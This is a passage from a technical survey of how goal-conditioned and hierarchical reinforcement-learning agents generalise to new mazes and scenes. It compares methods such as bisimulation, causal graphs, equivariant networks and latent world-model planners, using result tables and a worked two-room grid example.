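The policies don't need retraining in the new maze, but exploring it takes roughly a hundred times as long as a single trip. Like Belief-FB's test, this isn't zero-shot by Kirk and colleagues' standard. At a tenth of a second per step, exploring the complex maze would take about two hours and forty minutes, and each trip afterward would take under two minutes.

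### Skills in a new order

Recent work has extended hierarchies to skills more varied than walking. AgentOWL (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*) learns options. Each option is a policy paired with a goal, such as touching a key, and ends when that goal is reached. An option can call options learned earlier. AgentOWL chooses among options with a high-level policy, which it trains inside an abstract world model. This model predicts which goals will hold when an option finishes, without predicting the steps in between. A language model writes the world model as short Python programs, and the agent weights the programs by how well they fit its experience.

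Hierarchy can help an agent learn more goals. AgentOWL learned all 18 goals that the researchers set in the video game Montezuma's Revenge within a million steps, while a goal-conditioned deep Q-network and two other baselines stopped at 13. The agents met these goals in the same game they trained in, so the result isn't evidence about transfer.

In one of two tests of zero-shot generalisation, Piriyakulkij and colleagues moved the starting point in the game Private Eye, which normally always begins in the same place. AgentOWL's success rates on three goals it had previously mastered were then 2, 1 and 26 per cent. After it learned one more option, for returning to the usual start, it reached all three goals every time. It needed no new training on the goals themselves, but it did have to learn the route back, and the game's layout stayed the same.

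The second test used a robot arm that had to put a red block on a green one. Each block started in one of four positions, and the agents trained on 15 of the 16 possible arrangements. On the remaining one, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts, while an ordinary deep Q-network succeeded in 73 per cent. AgentOWL had already learned to lift the red block from each of its positions and to place it at each of the green block's positions, so only the pairing was new. This is good evidence that an agent can recombine separate skills, but it comes from a single unseen arrangement with no new obstacles.

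AgentOWL's policies for the Atari games would have trouble with a changed layout. To save computing time, Piriyakulkij and colleagues left platforms, ladders and other fixed objects out of the policies' inputs. If somebody moved a ladder, the low-level policy would have no direct way to detect the change.

### Reaching a subgoal in the right posture

A subgoal that gives only a position does not specify how the agent should arrive there. A humanoid can reach the right spot with one leg so far forward that it falls on its next step. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) examines which goals the low-level policy should receive to prevent this. An expert planner supplied correct subgoals, and the study compared a policy given only the next subgoal, one given only the final goal, and one given the next two subgoals.

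| Task | Next subgoal | Final goal | Next two subgoals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in a hallway | 20% | 86% | 100% |
| Fast ball in a winding maze | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Humanoid walking | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The car moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it touches a wall, so it has to prepare for a turn before it reaches the corner. A policy given only the next subgoal gets the direction of the turn too late to prepare. In the winding maze, this policy usually reached the goal, but took 510 steps on average instead of 335 because it entered corners too fast and bounced off the walls.

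The humanoid's policy did worse when its second target was further away. Success fell from 46 to 18 per cent when the third subgoal replaced the second, and to zero when the final goal did. The learned values became less accurate as the distance to that target grew, so the policy gained little from the more distant target.

Serris and colleagues trained and tested every agent in the same environment, so they did not measure transfer. The car and the ball also received their own coordinates, so they could have memorised the walls. The study shows that a low-level policy can fail even in the environment it was trained in, with a perfect planner above it. A failure in a new maze may also come from the low-level policy.

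### What each level should know

Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trade-off in deciding what to give each level. Let b be a set of inputs and c a part of that set. Write p for how often each input value occurs in training and q for how often it occurs in the new task. Then

D_KL(p(b) ‖ q(b)) ≥ D_KL(p(c) ‖ q(c)),

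where D_KL is the KL divergence. Adding an input can never make the new task look more like training. An Ant's joint angles, for example, vary in much the same way in any corridor, while its coordinates may take values it has never had.

The second theorem, by contrast, shows that extra inputs on average help a network reproduce the behaviour it is learning from. A policy that sees only the current observation can learn to follow corridors, but it can't learn to avoid a corridor it has already visited, because that requires memory. The policy needs enough information to learn more than simple movements, but not so much that its skills suit only one task.

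The first theorem measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, not how badly the agent will perform. A map of the maze changes completely when the walls do, so the inequality alone would be a reason not to give the planner the map. HiDe's planner still works because it applies the same update to every cell of any map. An unfamiliar input hurts performance when the network has memorised a response to each value, as a low-level policy with absolute subgoals can.

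For navigation, the evidence favours a low-level policy that receives only the state of the agent's body and a subgoal relative to that body, with no map or coordinates. The most direct support is HiDe's drop from 85 to 17 per cent with absolute subgoals. Abbasfar and colleagues also found that their skills transferred well only after they restricted the policy's input to features that affect how the Ant moves. The high level should receive the map, the agent's position and the final goal, and recompute the route for each layout, as the subgoal planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* does from a picture of the walls.

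Handling objects requires more than the body's state, since an arm can't grasp a block without knowing where it is. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a low level that received only an Ant's body state with one that also received information about a box, and found that the choice affected learning. *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* (2021) adds a middle level for skills that involve objects, so the lowest level can still use only the body's state.

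Unstable bodies may also need the second subgoal. Giving it as a displacement should keep the low-level policy independent of the maze. Serris and colleagues' humanoid already receives its subgoals this way, but it has walked only in an empty arena.

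## Priors that make the agent ignore irrelevant differences

Giving each level of an agent only the inputs it needs is easy when those inputs are separate numbers, such as joint angles and coordinates. A camera image mixes relevant and irrelevant information, and even a list of numbers may not separate cleanly into the two. Some researchers therefore train agents to ignore differences that shouldn't affect their behaviour, or build networks that can't respond to them. Both approaches need a rule for deciding which differences to ignore.

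### The same state in different scenery

The simplest prior is that visual details such as the background don't matter. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of environments that share their states, actions, goals and dynamics but look different. In environment e, the agent receives an observation x^e(s, b), where s is the underlying state and b is the irrelevant detail. Each observation can come from only one state, so the observations divide into blocks, one per state.

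The ideal encoder Φ gives two observations the same vector if they show the same state and different vectors otherwise. To train it, Han and colleagues need observations of the same state in different scenery, which they get by running the same sequence of actions in every training environment. The dynamics are shared and nearly deterministic, so a robot arm ends up in the same state each time. The training objective then has two parts:

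L_match = ‖ mean of k(Φ(x^e)) − mean of k(Φ(x^e′)) ‖²

L_spread = −E ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖²

The first part pulls matched observations from environments e and e′ together. The fixed random function k lets the comparison cover more than the average. The second part pushes randomly chosen observations apart. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the first part by mapping every observation to the same vector.

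Han and colleagues added these terms to Skew-Fit, an algorithm that compresses images into vectors and rewards the agent for bringing its vector close to the goal's. They trained a simulated arm with three sets of scenery and tested it in new scenery, including video backgrounds. In all four tasks, the new terms closed between half and two thirds of the gap between ordinary Skew-Fit and a version trained in a single environment. For example, the average error in a door's final angle fell from 0.194 to 0.106, compared with 0.057 for the single-environment version.

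This approach doesn't extend to walls. In the two-room grid, "up, up, right" from S puts the agent in the doorway in layout A but in the top left cell in layout B, so the matching step would treat two different places as one state. Matching the positions correctly and ignoring the walls wouldn't help either, because the encoder would remove the only information about where the door is. The agent would again see only its position, and no deterministic, memoryless policy can reach G in both layouts from position alone.

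### Grouping tasks by what they lead to

Bisimulation treats two states as equivalent, or bisimilar, if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. Repainting a room's walls produces a bisimilar state, but moving its door generally doesn't.

This definition assumes a single reward function, while a goal-conditioned agent has one for every goal. Han and colleagues suggest this as the reason why two bisimulation methods did worse than plain Skew-Fit in all four of their tasks, even with the true distance to the goal as a reward. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare pairs of state and goal instead. Without randomness, the distance between two such pairs is

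D(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ D(s₁′, g₁; s₂′, g₂),

where r and s′ are the reward and the next state when the agent follows its policy.

This example uses layout A with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, which ends the task. The journeys from S to the top left and from the top right to G each take two steps and produce the rewards 0, 1, so the distance between them is 0. The journey from S to the door produces the rewards 0, 0, 1, and its distance from either of the others is 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.71.

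Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that the values of two pairs can't differ by more than D. But pairs with the same value may need different behaviour. For example, the agent goes up in the first of these journeys and down in the second. The strict definition would separate the two journeys because it compares every action, and "up" makes progress in only one of them. Comparing every action takes a lot of computation, so in practice researchers compare only the actions the policy takes.

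The method also makes analogies. It trains an encoding ψ(s, g) of pairs to match D, and an encoding φ(s) of single states such that

φ(g) − φ(s) = ψ(s, g).

Suppose φ is a cell's coordinates, with S at (0, 0) and G at (2, 0). Moving from S to the top left cell is then encoded as (0, 2). Adding this to φ(G) gives (2, 2), the top right cell. We can therefore give the agent an example to repeat from a different starting point, instead of a goal. For a robot, the example might show someone opening a red drawer, while the robot has to open a blue one at a different angle.

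However, distances based on rewards can't produce these coordinates exactly. It takes two steps to go from S to the top left and two to return, so ψ must be the same for both. Then φ(top left) − φ(S) equals φ(S) − φ(top left), which is only possible if the two cells have the same encoding. A trained network has to compromise between the two requirements.

The compromise worked moderately well in unseen simulated scenes, which had drawers in random positions and colours and up to four irrelevant objects.

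| Test | Goal-conditioned bisimulation | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer | 53% | 48% |
| Drawer, video in background | 45% | 28% |
| Button and drawers | 44% | 52% |
| Button and drawers, video in background | 32% | 26% |
| Goal given by analogy | 40% | 28% |
| Goal given by analogy, video in background | 30% | 15% |

The method's advantages were clearest when the agent had to ignore a moving background or make an analogy. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps a task needs largely determines which other tasks count as similar to it.

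### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Abbasfar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing actions. Their method, USB+ATR, combines unsupervised skill discovery using bisimulation (USB) with an action-aware temporal representation (ATR). Its four parts train together, learning skills from recordings of a single layout.

**Encoding pairs.** The distance between two pairs of state and goal now depends on the recorded actions:

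‖ψ(s₁, g₁) − ψ(s₂, g₂)‖ ≈ ‖a₁ − a₂‖ + γ ‖ψ(s₁′, g₁) − ψ(s₂′, g₂)‖.

Going from S to the top left now resembles going from G to the top right, because both are "up, up". It no longer resembles going from the top right down to G.

**Embedding states.** The embedding φ uses these encodings only for consecutive states:

φ(s) − φ(s′) = ψ(s, s′) − average of ψ(x, x) over all states x.

This embedding is built from single steps, whereas HILP has to match travel times across the whole maze. In layout A, every step up has the same vector and every step right has another, so the embedding keeps the bends of the U-shaped corridor. A skill z that points right therefore represents moving right everywhere in the maze. When Abbasfar and colleagues replaced the subtracted average with ψ(s′, s′), the corresponding term from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, the success rate with a planner in new mazes fell from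 66 to 0.4 per cent.

**Hiding the layout.** A good embedding isn't enough if the policy also sees its coordinates. From S in layout A, the only way to make progress to the right is to go up and through the door, so a policy maximising its reward for the skill "right" would learn to go up at S. A second encoding, β, is meant to prevent this. It places two states close together if the same action shifts φ in the same way from both, and continues to do so from the states that follow:

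‖β(s₁) − β(s₂)‖ ≈ ‖Δφ(s₁, a) − Δφ(s₂, a)‖ + γ ‖β(s₁′) − β(s₂′)‖,

where Δφ(s, a) is the shift in φ when the agent takes action a in state s. Recordings seldom contain the same action in two given states, so a learned model predicts what would have happened.

The skill policy π(a | β(s), z) receives β(s) instead of the state. It is trained with HILP's directional reward, ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩, using the new embedding φ.

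For the Ant, β seems to depend mainly on posture. Abbasfar and colleagues found that β put similar postures close together even when they occurred far apart in the maze. They also assigned four of the Ant's skills to the arrow keys, which a person used to steer the Ant through an unseen maze.

But β still encodes some information about the walls. In layout A, a step right moves the agent from the top left cell but not from S, so β should give these cells different encodings. β also takes the full state as input, including coordinates, so β(S) stays the same when a door opens beside S. This matters less for an Ant, because its posture accounts for many of the differences in what an action does. The point has no posture, so β has mostly walls to encode. That may be why this method did worse than GCIQL and QRL in the point mazes when all three had a planner.

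### Testing the skills with a new controller

In the main test of the skills, a new high-level controller learned to combine them in unseen mazes, so the transfer wasn't fully zero-shot. The controller received a reward only at the goal and trained for up to 500,000 steps in medium-sized mazes and 800,000 in large ones.

The baselines included OPAL, which learns skills by copying stretches of the recordings, and a flat agent that learned in the new maze without any skills.

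| Recordings | Flat | OPAL | HILP | USB+ATR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point, navigate and stitch | 0% | 13% | 31% | 87% |
| Ant, navigate and stitch | 1% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| Ant, explore | 1% | 1% | 86% | 68% |
| Average of all ten settings | 1% | 44% | 52% | 83% |

USB+ATR has the best average because it never fails badly. OPAL beats it when the recordings show an Ant walking purposefully, but is useless when they show the Ant wandering. HILP beats USB+ATR on the wandering recordings. Someone with good recordings of an Ant could do better by copying them, without using bisimulation.

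The ablation, on navigate data from the large Ant maze, varied the embedding that supplies the reward and the policy's input.

| Embedding | Policy's input | New tasks, training maze | New mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HILP's | Full state | 72% | 45% |
| Action-based | Full state | 58% | 25% |
| HILP's | β | 0% | 0% |
| Reward-based, from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues | β | 0% | 0% |
| None (raw state) | β | 44% | 28% |
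| Action-based | β | 66% | 84% |

Neither component is enough alone. The encoding β relies on an action producing the same shift wherever the body responds to it in the same way, and HILP's embedding lacks this property because its geometry follows the maze's corridors. The combinations in the two rows of zeros also scored zero in the training maze, so they failed to produce usable skills at all. Raw coordinates partly have the property that β needs, which would explain why they did better than either learned alternative.

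The 84 per cent success rate also depends partly on an accurate model of the dynamics. It fell to 59 per cent with a much smaller model that had about ten times the prediction error.

### Hidden causes and a learned causal graph

Bisimulation groups states that behave alike, while a causal method tries to find which parts of the state influence which others. In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that goal-conditioned agents fail partly because of hidden confounders, unobserved causes that affect both the state and the goal. For example, if a robot has only lifted cubes, the object's shape affects both what the robot sees and what its goals look like. The robot can learn to rely on this link, which no longer holds when the object is a sphere.

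The standard correction is called backdoor adjustment. If z is the confounder, then

P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) P(z),

where do(s) means setting the state from outside, whatever would normally have caused it. The sum weights each value of z by how common it is overall, not by how often it accompanies s.

Since nobody observes z, DSAP uses a learned causal graph in its place. The graph has an arrow from each state variable, and from the action, to every variable it influences at the next time step. Training fits the arrows to recorded steps and penalises unnecessary arrows. An encoder turns the state into features, the graph filters them, and a decoder produces a simplified state. The policy receives this simplified state, the graph and the goal. DSAP averages over several sampled graphs to approximate the sum.

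Wang and colleagues prove that the data determine a single correct graph, and that with this graph the simplified state keeps everything that can causally affect the reward. They also prove that a better policy brings the training data closer to the goals, which should improve the graph. The first proof assumes that all the state variables are observable, which is awkward because the method is meant to deal with a hidden cause.

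In the robot tests, the Lift task used a sphere instead of a cube, the Wipe task used a table with more friction, and the Stack task used blocks of different shapes and colours, with an immovable block in the scene.

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm | 24% | 22% | 26% |
| Bisimulation for a single reward | 61% | 52% | 43% |
| GRADER, an earlier causal method | 89% | 82% | 87% |
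| DSAP | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| DSAP without the simplified state | 70% | 72% | 58% |

Results varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs, so DSAP's leads over GRADER in Lift and Stack are small. More surprisingly, DSAP with a wrong graph still did better than DSAP without the simplified state (last two rows), especially in Stack, so some of the benefit probably comes from the extra network rather than from correct causal knowledge.

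DSAP also needs a state that is already divided into separate variables, which Wang and colleagues name as its main limitation. Training in only one layout creates another problem. Suppose the state in the two-room grid includes the door's position, and the agent trains only in layout A. The door's position never varies, so the recordings contain no evidence that it influences anything, and a method that penalises unnecessary arrows will leave out any arrow from the door's position.

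### Symmetry

Some invariances don't have to be learned. If a robot arm's table, object and goal all rotate by the same angle, the correct movement rotates too. A network with this property is called equivariant. For a rotation h,

π\*(hs, hg) = h π\*(s, g) and Q\*(hs, ha, hg) = Q\*(s, a, g),

provided that the rotation changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for goal-conditioned agents and build it into CRL for rotations in steps of 45 degrees.

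CRL scores an action by the inner product of two vectors, one for the state and action and the other for the goal. Suppose there are four rotations instead of eight, and each vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). The score is 1. Rotating everything by 90 degrees shifts both vectors to (0, 1, 0, 0), and the score is still 1. Rotating only the goal lowers the score to 0, because the same push no longer leads there. A simpler design would add up the four numbers in each vector, so that rotating either vector would have no effect. The score would then be 1 in every case, and the agent couldn't tell a push towards the goal from a push away from it. When Tangri and colleagues tested this design, the agent learned far less efficiently.

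The equivariant version helped most when data was scarce.

| Task and number of demonstrations | CRL | Equivariant CRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach, 5 | 57% | 90% |
| Reach, 10 | 90% | 97% |
| Push (Fetch arm), 10 | 28% | 36% |
| Push (Fetch arm), 50 | 41% | 47% |
| Push (Sawyer arm), 10 | 45% | 60% |
| Push (Sawyer arm), 50 | 68% | 73% |

In a separate test where the goals hardly varied in position, a version of ordinary CRL did best. None of these experiments withheld particular rotations from training, so they measure learning efficiency, not transfer.

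*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports a more direct test. An equivariant planner's final orientation error was the same, to within a few millionths of a degree, in the rotations it had trained on and in four it hadn't. An unconstrained network's error rose by about 75 per cent, to 48.7 degrees, in the unfamiliar rotations. Equivariance guarantees equal error in familiar and unfamiliar rotations but not low error, and the equivariant planner closed only about half of the gap to the goal orientation.

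### When obstacles break the symmetry

The condition on dynamics fails when there is an obstacle that the network can't see. Rotating the two-room grid by 180 degrees moves S to the top right cell and G to the top left, and turns "up" into "down". An equivariant agent that correctly goes up from S to reach G in layout A must therefore go down from the top right to reach the top left, even though the door is immediately to its left.

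Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show how far such an error can spread. Let ε_R and ε_P be the errors that the false symmetry causes in the reward and the dynamics of a single step, and V_max the largest possible value. Then the error in the learned values is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × max (ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P).

With γ = 0.99, the worst single-step error can grow a hundredfold and affect places far from the obstacle. Chang and colleagues added obstacles to a grid where the agent saw only its own coordinates and the goal's. As they added more, a strictly equivariant deep Q-network got worse much faster than ordinary ones.

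Their remedy trains two models to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ greatly, the agent switches to a network without the symmetry. This agent kept performing well however many obstacles there were, but it trained among the same obstacles it was tested on. In a new layout, it would need new experience to learn where the symmetry fails.

Giving the agent a map works better in principle, as long as the map rotates along with everything else. Layout B is layout A rotated by 180 degrees, so an equivariant agent that sees the map and has learned every journey in A can solve B without training there. It learned to go "left, left" from the top right to the top left in A, so it goes "right, right" from S to G in B. But this works only for rotated copies of familiar mazes, which most new mazes are not.

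Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to skills in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They prove that restricting the search to symmetric solutions does not rule out the best solution, but again only if the environment is symmetric.

### A wall matters for the route, not for the step

The main objection to all these methods is that the wrong invariance discards information the agent needs. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes puzzle-solving networks with a built-in rule that a puzzle's symbols are interchangeable, as the digits in Sudoku are. The researchers had to drop this rule for mazes because a wall can't be swapped with a start or end point.

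Often no fixed choice of what to ignore is correct, because what is irrelevant depends on the goal. The microwave door in Abbasfar and colleagues' kitchen example doesn't matter to a robot moving a kettle, but it does if the robot's next goal is to put a cup in the microwave. An encoder that always ignores the door would make that second goal impossible. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compare pairs of state and goal, which at least allows what is ignored to differ between goals.

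In a maze, the differences an agent can ignore depend on whether it is avoiding obstacles or planning a route. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) tested a wheeled robot whose policy detected nearby obstacles with a laser scanner but had no map. Training on varied maps taught it to avoid collisions, but it succeeded in only 70.3 per cent of mazes, often running out of time because it didn't commit to a long detour. When a classical route planner supplied the direction of the next subgoal, a policy without memory succeeded in 98.8 per cent.

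An encoding like β should therefore be used only in the policy that moves the body. If the walls were also hidden from the planner or controller, the agent would fail in new mazes no matter how well its skills transferred.

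## Planning with maps and learned world models

If the policy that moves the body ignores the walls, another part of the agent has to find the route. That part can plan during the test by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best one.

### Learning steps and computing routes

The argument for searching at test time is that the result of one action usually depends only on what is next to the agent, whereas the distance to a goal depends on every wall that affects the route. The agent should therefore learn what single actions do and use that knowledge to recalculate distances by searching whenever the layout changes.

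In the two-room grid, six cells besides the door are free in both layouts, and each allows four moves, which makes 24 combinations of cell and move. Moving the door changes the result of only four of them, the sideways steps from the four corners into the middle column. But it changes the first move needed for all nine journeys from the left room to the right room. If the agent also sees the walls, even those four steps follow the familiar rule that a move succeeds unless a wall blocks it.

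A planner finds a route by searching over sequences of moves. In layout B, a planner with a correct model can try all 16 two-move sequences from S and find that only "right, right" ends at G. The shortest route in layout A takes six moves, and there are 4,096 sequences of that length. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by four, so a practical planner can't check them all one by one.

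### Planning on a map

Value iteration, a classical method much like the one in HiDe's planner, avoids this by repeatedly updating the values of all the cells at once:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in s. Each repetition carries information about the goal one step further. It reaches S after two repetitions in layout B and six in layout A.

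Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built this calculation into a neural network. The first part turns a picture of the map into a reward for every cell, ideally high at the goal and low near obstacles. The second part applies a 3×3 filter for each action across the grid and keeps the highest result in each cell. This amounts to one round of value iteration, because a move can only reach a neighbouring cell. The network repeats the round K times, and a small policy then picks a move from the values around the agent. The researchers trained the whole network to imitate optimal moves.

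Ordinary image networks easily learned to solve the training maps but generalised poorly to new ones. Tamar and colleagues accept that such a network could succeed if its training data covered every arrangement of obstacles, and they present built-in planning as a way to reduce the data needed. Two years later, *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a successor to their planning network on small maps, and it also worked on much larger, unseen ones.

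These planners still depend on familiar conditions. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that a value iteration network can plan in a new grid if its observations and local dynamics resemble those in training. The network also needs enough repetitions, K, for information about the goal G to reach the start S, and K = 4 would be too few in layout A.

### A map that doesn't match the agent's coordinates

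In *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps*, Zhao and Wong (2024) gave agents maps of simulated 3D mazes. Each map is a grid of walls and free cells with the start and goal marked. The agent also receives its own position, direction and speed, but no information about how the map's cells correspond to its coordinates. Because it has to turn and pick up speed, it can't simply carry out a list of moves from cell to cell.

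The MMN agent is based on MuZero, an algorithm that plays games such as Go by searching with a learned model. One network, called a hypermodel, takes a maze's map as input and outputs the weights of a second network, which predicts the result of each action in that maze. The agent then searches through these predictions. Mazes share small patterns of walls, such as corners and dead ends, so the hypermodel can in principle treat a new maze as a new combination of familiar patterns.

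Zhao and Wong trained MMN on 20 mazes of 13×13 cells, with goals at most five cells away, and tested it on 20 new mazes without letting it explore them first. A model-free agent with the same map also did well on short journeys in the new mazes, but MMN did better on longer ones.

For journeys from one corner of the maze to the opposite one, both agents got help from a "landmark oracle", a program that calculates the shortest path on the map and gives the agent a subgoal every five cells. MMN reached the far corner in 16 of the 20 new mazes. The model-free agent reached it in nine of those 16 and in none of the other four. Since the oracle had already found the route, this experiment tests how well an agent follows a route through unfamiliar corridors. When MMN missed a subgoal, it could head directly for the next one, while the model-free agent often got stuck.

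Zhao and Wong tried using a simple controller to follow a path that a program had planned on the map. This approach failed quickly when the map contained mistakes or the agent's position was uncertain, whereas MMN's performance declined more gradually.

### PLDM step by step

PLDM, the planner that worked in new mazes after training in only five, starts from a picture of the maze. Sobal and colleagues train it in three steps.

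1. An encoder h turns the picture s₀ into an internal representation, z₀ = h(s₀).
2. A predictor f takes a representation and an action and outputs the next representation. It then continues from its own output, so ẑ_t = f(ẑ_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), starting from ẑ₀ = z₀.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce Σ_t ‖ẑ_t − h(s_t)‖², the gap between the predictions and the encodings of what the recording shows at each step.

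On its own, the third step has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every picture the same vector and all the predictions are perfect. Researchers call this collapse, and PLDM prevents it with extra terms in the training objective. Two terms penalise features that vary too little, one across trajectories and the other across time within a trajectory. Another penalises features that duplicate each other. A small extra network must also predict the agent's action from two successive encodings, which is possible only if the encodings capture how the agent moved.

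For accurate prediction, the representation must also include information about the walls, because a push to the right moves the agent in open space but not against a wall. The training uses no rewards or goals, and the examples can come from random movement.

During a test, PLDM encodes the current picture and a picture of the goal g, then looks for actions that minimise

Σ_t ‖h(g) − ẑ_t‖,

the total distance between the predicted representations and the goal's. Its search method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), adds random noise to an action sequence to make many variants and predicts where each would lead. It then averages the variants, giving much more weight to the better ones. The agent carries out the first action, or the first four in the mazes, and plans again from a new picture. This stops prediction errors from building up over the whole journey.

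The maze version of PLDM has only about 54,000 weights. Its predictor has three layers of 3×3 filters, so apart from an overall rescaling, each predicted value depends on a small neighbourhood, as in value iteration networks. PLDM used the same encoder as most of the model-free baselines in the tests with two fixed rooms, but Sobal and colleagues designed a separate encoder for it in the mazes. Testing the baselines with that encoder would help show how much of PLDM's advantage comes from planning.

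Evaluation takes about 100 times longer with planning than with a model-free method, which runs its policy once per step. In the larger mazes of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, PLDM evaluates up to 250 sequences of up to 250 steps, or 62,500 predicted steps, each time it replans. During training, it predicted only 14 steps ahead. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a fast policy to copy the planner where speed matters, although this would store the routes in a network's weights again.

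### The remaining learned distance

PLDM still uses one learned distance between a predicted representation and the goal's. This causes little trouble when the planner looks far enough ahead to reach the goal. With a shorter horizon, the planner has to rely on this distance to choose a direction, so walls become a problem again.

Suppose the representation of each cell in the two-room grid is its coordinates. In layout A, S is 2 units from G in a straight line. The only route first goes up to the top left cell, which is 2.8 units from G, and after four steps the agent is again 2 units away. A planner that looks at most four steps ahead and scores only the final position finds nothing better than staying at S. If it looks five steps ahead, it finds a position closer to G and takes the route.

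*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) calls such places latent traps and finds them behind walls, at corners and in dead ends. In one Ant maze, a planner stopped making progress about halfway to the goal. The paper's method uses a memory of the current episode to push the agent out of the trap, without further training.

Traps can be common even when the walls never move. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar planner, LeWM, in two rooms with a fixed doorway. It succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the goal was 25 recorded steps away and 27 per cent at 75 steps. For one typical goal, straight-line distance between representations ranked positions correctly within 12 pixels of the goal, but over both rooms its rank correlation with the true path length was −0.17, slightly worse than a random ranking.

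You and colleagues then changed only how the planner measures distance. They took a sample of training pictures, linked each to others with similar representations, and measured distance along the links. Success rose to at least 94.6 per cent at every distance. The new measure also did better than the old one when the simulator replaced the learned predictor, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the original failures. The old measure still did worse when the planner tried four times as many action sequences.

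This repair would not transfer easily because the linked pictures all come from one layout. In a maze with different walls, every picture would be unfamiliar and the stored links would describe the old routes. The planner would need pictures from the new maze, much as Abbasfar and colleagues' planner needed 50,000 states sampled there.

### Planning at two time scales

Another way to escape a trap is to plan in longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduces HWM, which adds a second predictor to an existing world model. The low-level predictor forecasts the next moment, as in PLDM. The high-level predictor forecasts a state many steps later from a macro-action, a short vector that summarises the actions in between. Another network, trained on recordings, computes these summaries. For a robot arm, a macro-action of four numbers can represent a few seconds of movement.

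HWM plans from the top down:

1. It searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal.
2. It takes the first state in this plan as a subgoal.
3. It searches for ordinary actions that lead to the subgoal.
4. The agent carries out the beginning of this plan, observes the result and replans.

Both predictors use the same representation, so the low-level planner can aim for the subgoal directly. To keep the search realistic, HWM limits macro-actions to the range that occurred in training.

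To predict two seconds ahead, the arm's low-level predictor takes up to 16 steps, while the high-level predictor takes one. The low-level predictor was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level predictor was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. Compressing actions into macro-actions also makes the search easier. When the researchers used plain lists of actions instead, success on the longest journeys in new mazes fell from 83 to 37 per cent.

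#### Moving a cup with a robot arm

In one test, HWM controlled a real robot arm in a scene that was not in the training data. The arm had to move a cup or a box to a new position, or open and close drawers. Moving a cup poses its own difficulty because the gripper has to go to the cup before it can go to the target.

| Method | Goal given as | Cup | Box | Drawers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
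| VJEPA2-AC, a flat planner | Image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| VJEPA2-AC with HWM | Image | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo, a learned policy | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST, a learned policy | Words | 52% | 18% | – |
| π0.5, a learned policy | Words | 68% | 36% | – |

The comparison with the flat planner is the most informative, because HWM uses the same low-level model. The researchers also tested the flat planner with a hand-made subgoal, a picture of the arm grasping the object. Its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent with both the cup and the box. The model could therefore predict the necessary movements, but the search hadn't found them without the subgoal. HWM also scored 80 per cent with the hand-made subgoals, only slightly better than with its own.

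The difference between 70 per cent for HWM and 68 per cent for π0.5 is much harder to interpret. π0.5 received language goals and an extra wrist-camera view, and had trained on far more data. The researchers also tried several instructions and marked the target with a plate before they found wording that worked. HWM's 50 trials with the cup covered only ten arrangements, and repeats of an arrangement nearly always ended the same way, so the true success rate is less certain than the number of trials suggests. The π models have no drawer scores because the robot had broken the drawer during Octo's test.

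#### Pushing a block over longer distances

In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Each start and goal pair came from one recorded trajectory, and the number of steps between them varied.

| Method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HILP | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GCIQL | 40% | 25% | 7.5% |
| HIQL | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| DINO-WM, a flat planner | 84% | 55% | 17% |
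| DINO-WM with HWM | 89% | 78% | 61% |

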